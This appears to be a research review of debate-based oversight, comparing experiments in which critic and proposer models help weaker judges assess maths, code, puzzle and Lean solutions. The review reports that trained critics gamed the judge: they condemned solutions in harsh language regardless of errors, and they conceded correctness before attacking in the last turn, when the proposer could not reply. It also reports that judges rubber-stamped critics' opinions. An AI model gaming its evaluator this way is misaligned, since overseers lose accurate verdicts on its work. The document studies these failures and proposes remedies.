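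In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to argue for assigned answers to questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points as the debaters improved, but it didn't rise when a model learned to persuade the judge without an opponent. The debaters' replies to each other seemed to add little.

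### Better answers and worse verdicts

The closest parallel to the Google DeepMind experiment is a concurrent one that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters played both proposer and critic, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The problems were the harder ones in MATH, a public set of competition mathematics problems. The researchers compared debate with training on the judge's verdict alone and with training on the true answers. They tried debates of two and four turns. In the four-turn version, the proposer replied to the critique and the critic had the last word.

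The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. It was highest with true rewards, lowest with the judge alone, and in between with both forms of debate.

Meanwhile, the judge's share of correct verdicts in the four-turn debate fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. In the four-turn version, it would call the solution correct at first, then attack it in the final message, when the proposer could no longer reply.

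Accuracy could still rise because the proposer learns from differences between rewards, not from their overall level. The training method compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those that earned more than the group's average. In the hypothetical example below, three-quarters of the solutions are correct.

| Critic | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Difference | Correct verdicts |
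|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 74% |
| Harsh | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 39% |
| Overwhelming | 0% | 0% | none | 25% |

The harsh critic nearly halves the share of correct verdicts, but a right solution still earns 15 points more than a wrong one, so training favours right solutions about as strongly as before. The last row is close to the result at Google DeepMind before the word limit was added, when the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues suggest in their post about that experiment that a critic with an advantage can be seen as debate working as intended, since the proposer then has to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution.

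These false rejections resemble the excess caution that comes from using an ensemble's minimum score, except that the critic gets harsher during training, while a reward model's harshness is fixed. False objections may also work better against some correct solutions than others, and the proposer would then learn to write whatever is hardest to attack.

The gain in accuracy is fairly weak evidence for debate. It comes from a single random seed, and the researchers worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and they think this is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to work within that limit, which would help explain why accuracy rose even with the judge alone.

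The evidence that critics exploit the judge is stronger. The same pattern appeared, more slowly, when the Qwen model was also the judge, and it matches what happened at Google DeepMind when there was no word limit. The Qwen judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, and debate with this judge had no clear advantage over the judge alone.

The researchers blame the rules of the game, because the critic gains from every rejection and speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both players write their final statements at the same time. *RLAC* (2025) describes a stricter remedy, which rewards the critic only for objections that turn out to be true, not for sounding severe. The critic proposes a check that the answer is likely to fail, such as a test case for a program, and an external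 validator decides whether it does. But the method needs a validator that can settle each objection, and developers mostly use judges for tasks that have no such validator.

### Searching a tree of debates

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n selection instead of reinforcement learning, which is expensive and makes it hard to tell which part of a debate helps when it changes both players at once. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. A smaller Qwen model judged every debate, and the score was the probability that it would answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. The questions were programming problems, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet answered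 correctly at most 60% of the time.

This design makes it possible to strengthen either player without generating new text. Rank the N solutions by score, with rank N the best. If the proposer draws n solutions at random, with replacement, and submits the best of them, it submits the solution of rank k with probability

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 solutions, the best one has a 2% chance of being selected at n = 1 and an 18% chance at n = 10. The critic chooses among critiques by the same formula with the ranking reversed, so a stronger critic more often picks critiques that lower the judge's score. Each solution's value is the judge's average score over the critiques, weighted by the critic's probability of choosing each one. The proposer then selects among solutions by value.

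When the proposer faced the judge alone, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems, even as the judge's scores there rose. Adding a critic reduced this overfitting on the programming and Lean problems, where the judge's scores fell and accuracy rose. Strengthening the critic from one draw to ten made almost no difference on any of the three tasks.

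A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles, but on Lean it lowered accuracy, and the judge accepted more proofs. The instructions forbade the proposer to concede, so it defended faulty proofs as firmly as sound ones. This was also true on the other tasks, but a judge can trace a short program or compare two grids by reading them. Without running a Lean proof, it is harder to see whether a step works, which may be why the rebuttals misled the judge there.

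Longer debates also use more computation, so the researchers gave the proposer an equal amount of extra reasoning without a critic. This helped less than debate on programming problems and puzzles, but more on Lean. The general pattern held with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions chosen more randomly.

The experiment did not detect a difference from stronger critics, but one could still exist. Harder selection puts more weight on fewer critiques, so the estimates get noisier as the effect should get larger. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, where it was better at working out an input that made the program fail.

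A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post separates two uses of extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many critiques gives a steadier estimate of each solution's quality, while picking the most damaging critique gives a tougher test. Averaging had a large effect, but picking the most damaging critique had little effect except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

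This makes the debate look more like an ensemble than you would expect from its rules. If each critique turns the judge into a slightly different evaluator, most of the benefit of extra critiques came from averaging those evaluators' scores, not from taking the lowest one.

### Whether developers need to train the critic

Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that a frozen critic with good instructions is enough on most questions. Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, because in their preliminary runs frozen critics did no better than the judge alone.

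The most likely explanation is that the two experiments put very different amounts of pressure on the judge. The strongest selection Arcadia Alignment applied to the proposer was choosing the best of 20 solutions, which by the usual formula moves it about 2 nats from its starting point. This selection can only pick solutions that Sonnet already writes. Reinforcement learning can move the proposer much further, and it can spread an exploit from one problem to all the others. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't show exploits spreading between questions. It also suggests that a stronger critic may start to matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the frozen one. In some of its tests with a critic, accuracy was starting to fall at the strongest selection, which may be an early sign of such exploitation.

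The experiments also differed in how many of a frozen critic's critiques they used to score each solution. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, a solution's value with an unoptimised critic is the judge's average score over 50 critiques. In Google DeepMind's training runs, the judge saw one critique per solution and voted eight times. If that critique missed the mistake, the solution was rewarded anyway. A frozen critic would therefore look weaker in training than in Arcadia Alignment's tree, even if its critiques were just as good.

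The critic's instructions may also matter. Arcadia Alignment's prompt forbade the critic to concede, while Google DeepMind's default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. If the frozen critics also had that default prompt, they would have kept conceding, as the trained critics did at first, and given the proposer little opposition. Training might then have partly added persistence, which a different prompt could supply without training.

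The tasks also differed. A critic can often refute a program with one failing input or a puzzle solution with one wrong cell, but a flawed step in a solution to a competition math problem doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong.

Both of these conflicting results rest on little evidence, since one comes from 28 questions and the other from a few preliminary runs. They are compatible if a frozen critic is good enough for light selection but falls behind a proposer that trains against it for a long time. To test this, researchers could train proposers on the same problems against frozen and trained critics, and vary the number of critiques the judge averages over. If averaging explains most of Arcadia Alignment's result, the frozen critic should catch up as that number grows.

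### When an untrained critic helps

An untrained critic is useful only if it notices errors that the judge misses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured this on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. In each pairing, a stronger model was both proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer was the judge. The critic read the solution and decided whether to agree with it. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

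The study scores the judge by *macro-F1*. For right answers, F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of this and the F1 for wrong answers. If a proposer is right 60% of the time, a judge that accepts everything is correct 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375, because its F1 for wrong answers is zero.

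The last column of the table shows how often the judge worked through the solution itself in a sample of its correct verdicts. The first figure is without a critic and the second is with one.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Macro-F1 without critic | Macro-F1 with critic | Gain (95% interval) | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 (0.105 to 0.178) | 99%, then 98% |
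| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.140 (0.061 to 0.227) | 88%, then 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.157 (0.062 to 0.258) | 100%, then 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.014 (−0.009 to 0.037) | 82%, then 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.002 (−0.034 to 0.031) | 67%, then 53% |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong than the judge was alone. With the critic's help, the judge came within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, so it had little to add. These judges also did less checking of their own once they had a critic's opinion, and tended to summarise that opinion instead. Because both problems occurred in both pairings, the study can't show which one made debate fail. The successful pairings were also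 the most capable ones, and the researchers treat their condition as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

Adding more text from the proposer's side did not have the same effect. When two proposers each defended their own solution, macro-F1 did not change significantly for the larger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

The gain from adding a critic depends heavily on how badly the judge does alone. For the larger Qwen pairing, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, and to 3.3 when they used the 122-billion-parameter model as the judge. With both changes, it was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant. Macro-F1 with a critic stayed between 0.833 and 0.847 throughout. A developer with a better judge may therefore get most of the benefit of debate without a critic.

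The measured benefit of debate also depends on the baseline. *When does debate help a weak judge?* adds three pairings on mathematics, and in two of them debate beat a proposer that defends its own solution. But such a proposer can mislead the judge, and in reward training the judge normally sees only the solution. Against a solution-only baseline, the gpt-oss pairing did not improve in mathematics, where its macro-F1 was 0.746 with debate and 0.750 without. Only four of the eight combinations of models and task improved by more than about one point.

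A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split, and that a critic who is free to agree isn't really an adversary. The researchers answered the first objection by reporting balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, which rose by 13 to 14 points in the three successful pairings in the table. They accepted the second objection, since their critics had no incentive to invent faults and mostly erred by failing to object. The study therefore measures how much honest objections help a judge when the critic hasn't been trained in a way that teaches it to make false ones.

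### Critics that share the judge's blind spots

When the critic misses the same error as the judge, its agreement with the proposer may even make the judge more confident. In the post's larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The post concludes that the judge was probably rubber-stamping the critic's opinion. Part of the drop must come from harder questions, because critics tend to get those wrong. The high rates of checking in the table don't rule out rubber-stamping, because they cover only correct verdicts.

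A critic with no more skill than the judge could still help if it made different mistakes. Suppose each misses 30 of 100 wrong answers. If they miss the same 30, the critic adds nothing. If their misses are independent, both miss only about 9, and a judge that checked every objection could in principle reject the other 91. Their skill is equal in both cases, so comparing the critic's overall score with the judge's, as the study does, doesn't show how many errors they share. The two failed pairings don't show this either, because their judges had largely stopped checking.

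In the test with a stronger judge, the same 122-billion-parameter Qwen model was both critic and judge, yet reading the critic's opening message raised the judge's macro-F1 from 0.801 to 0.847. The critic evidently caught some errors that the same model missed as a judge, perhaps because it had different instructions or because the solution had in effect been checked twice. This kind of gain probably comes from correcting slips that a model can find when it looks again, not false beliefs that it holds in both roles.

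Another commenter suggested trying critics from a different model family, which might raise different objections. The researchers thought critics and judges from the same family probably share failures, and planned to test this. But Kohli found with a panel of nine judges that models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes, so changing the critic's family may help less than it seems.
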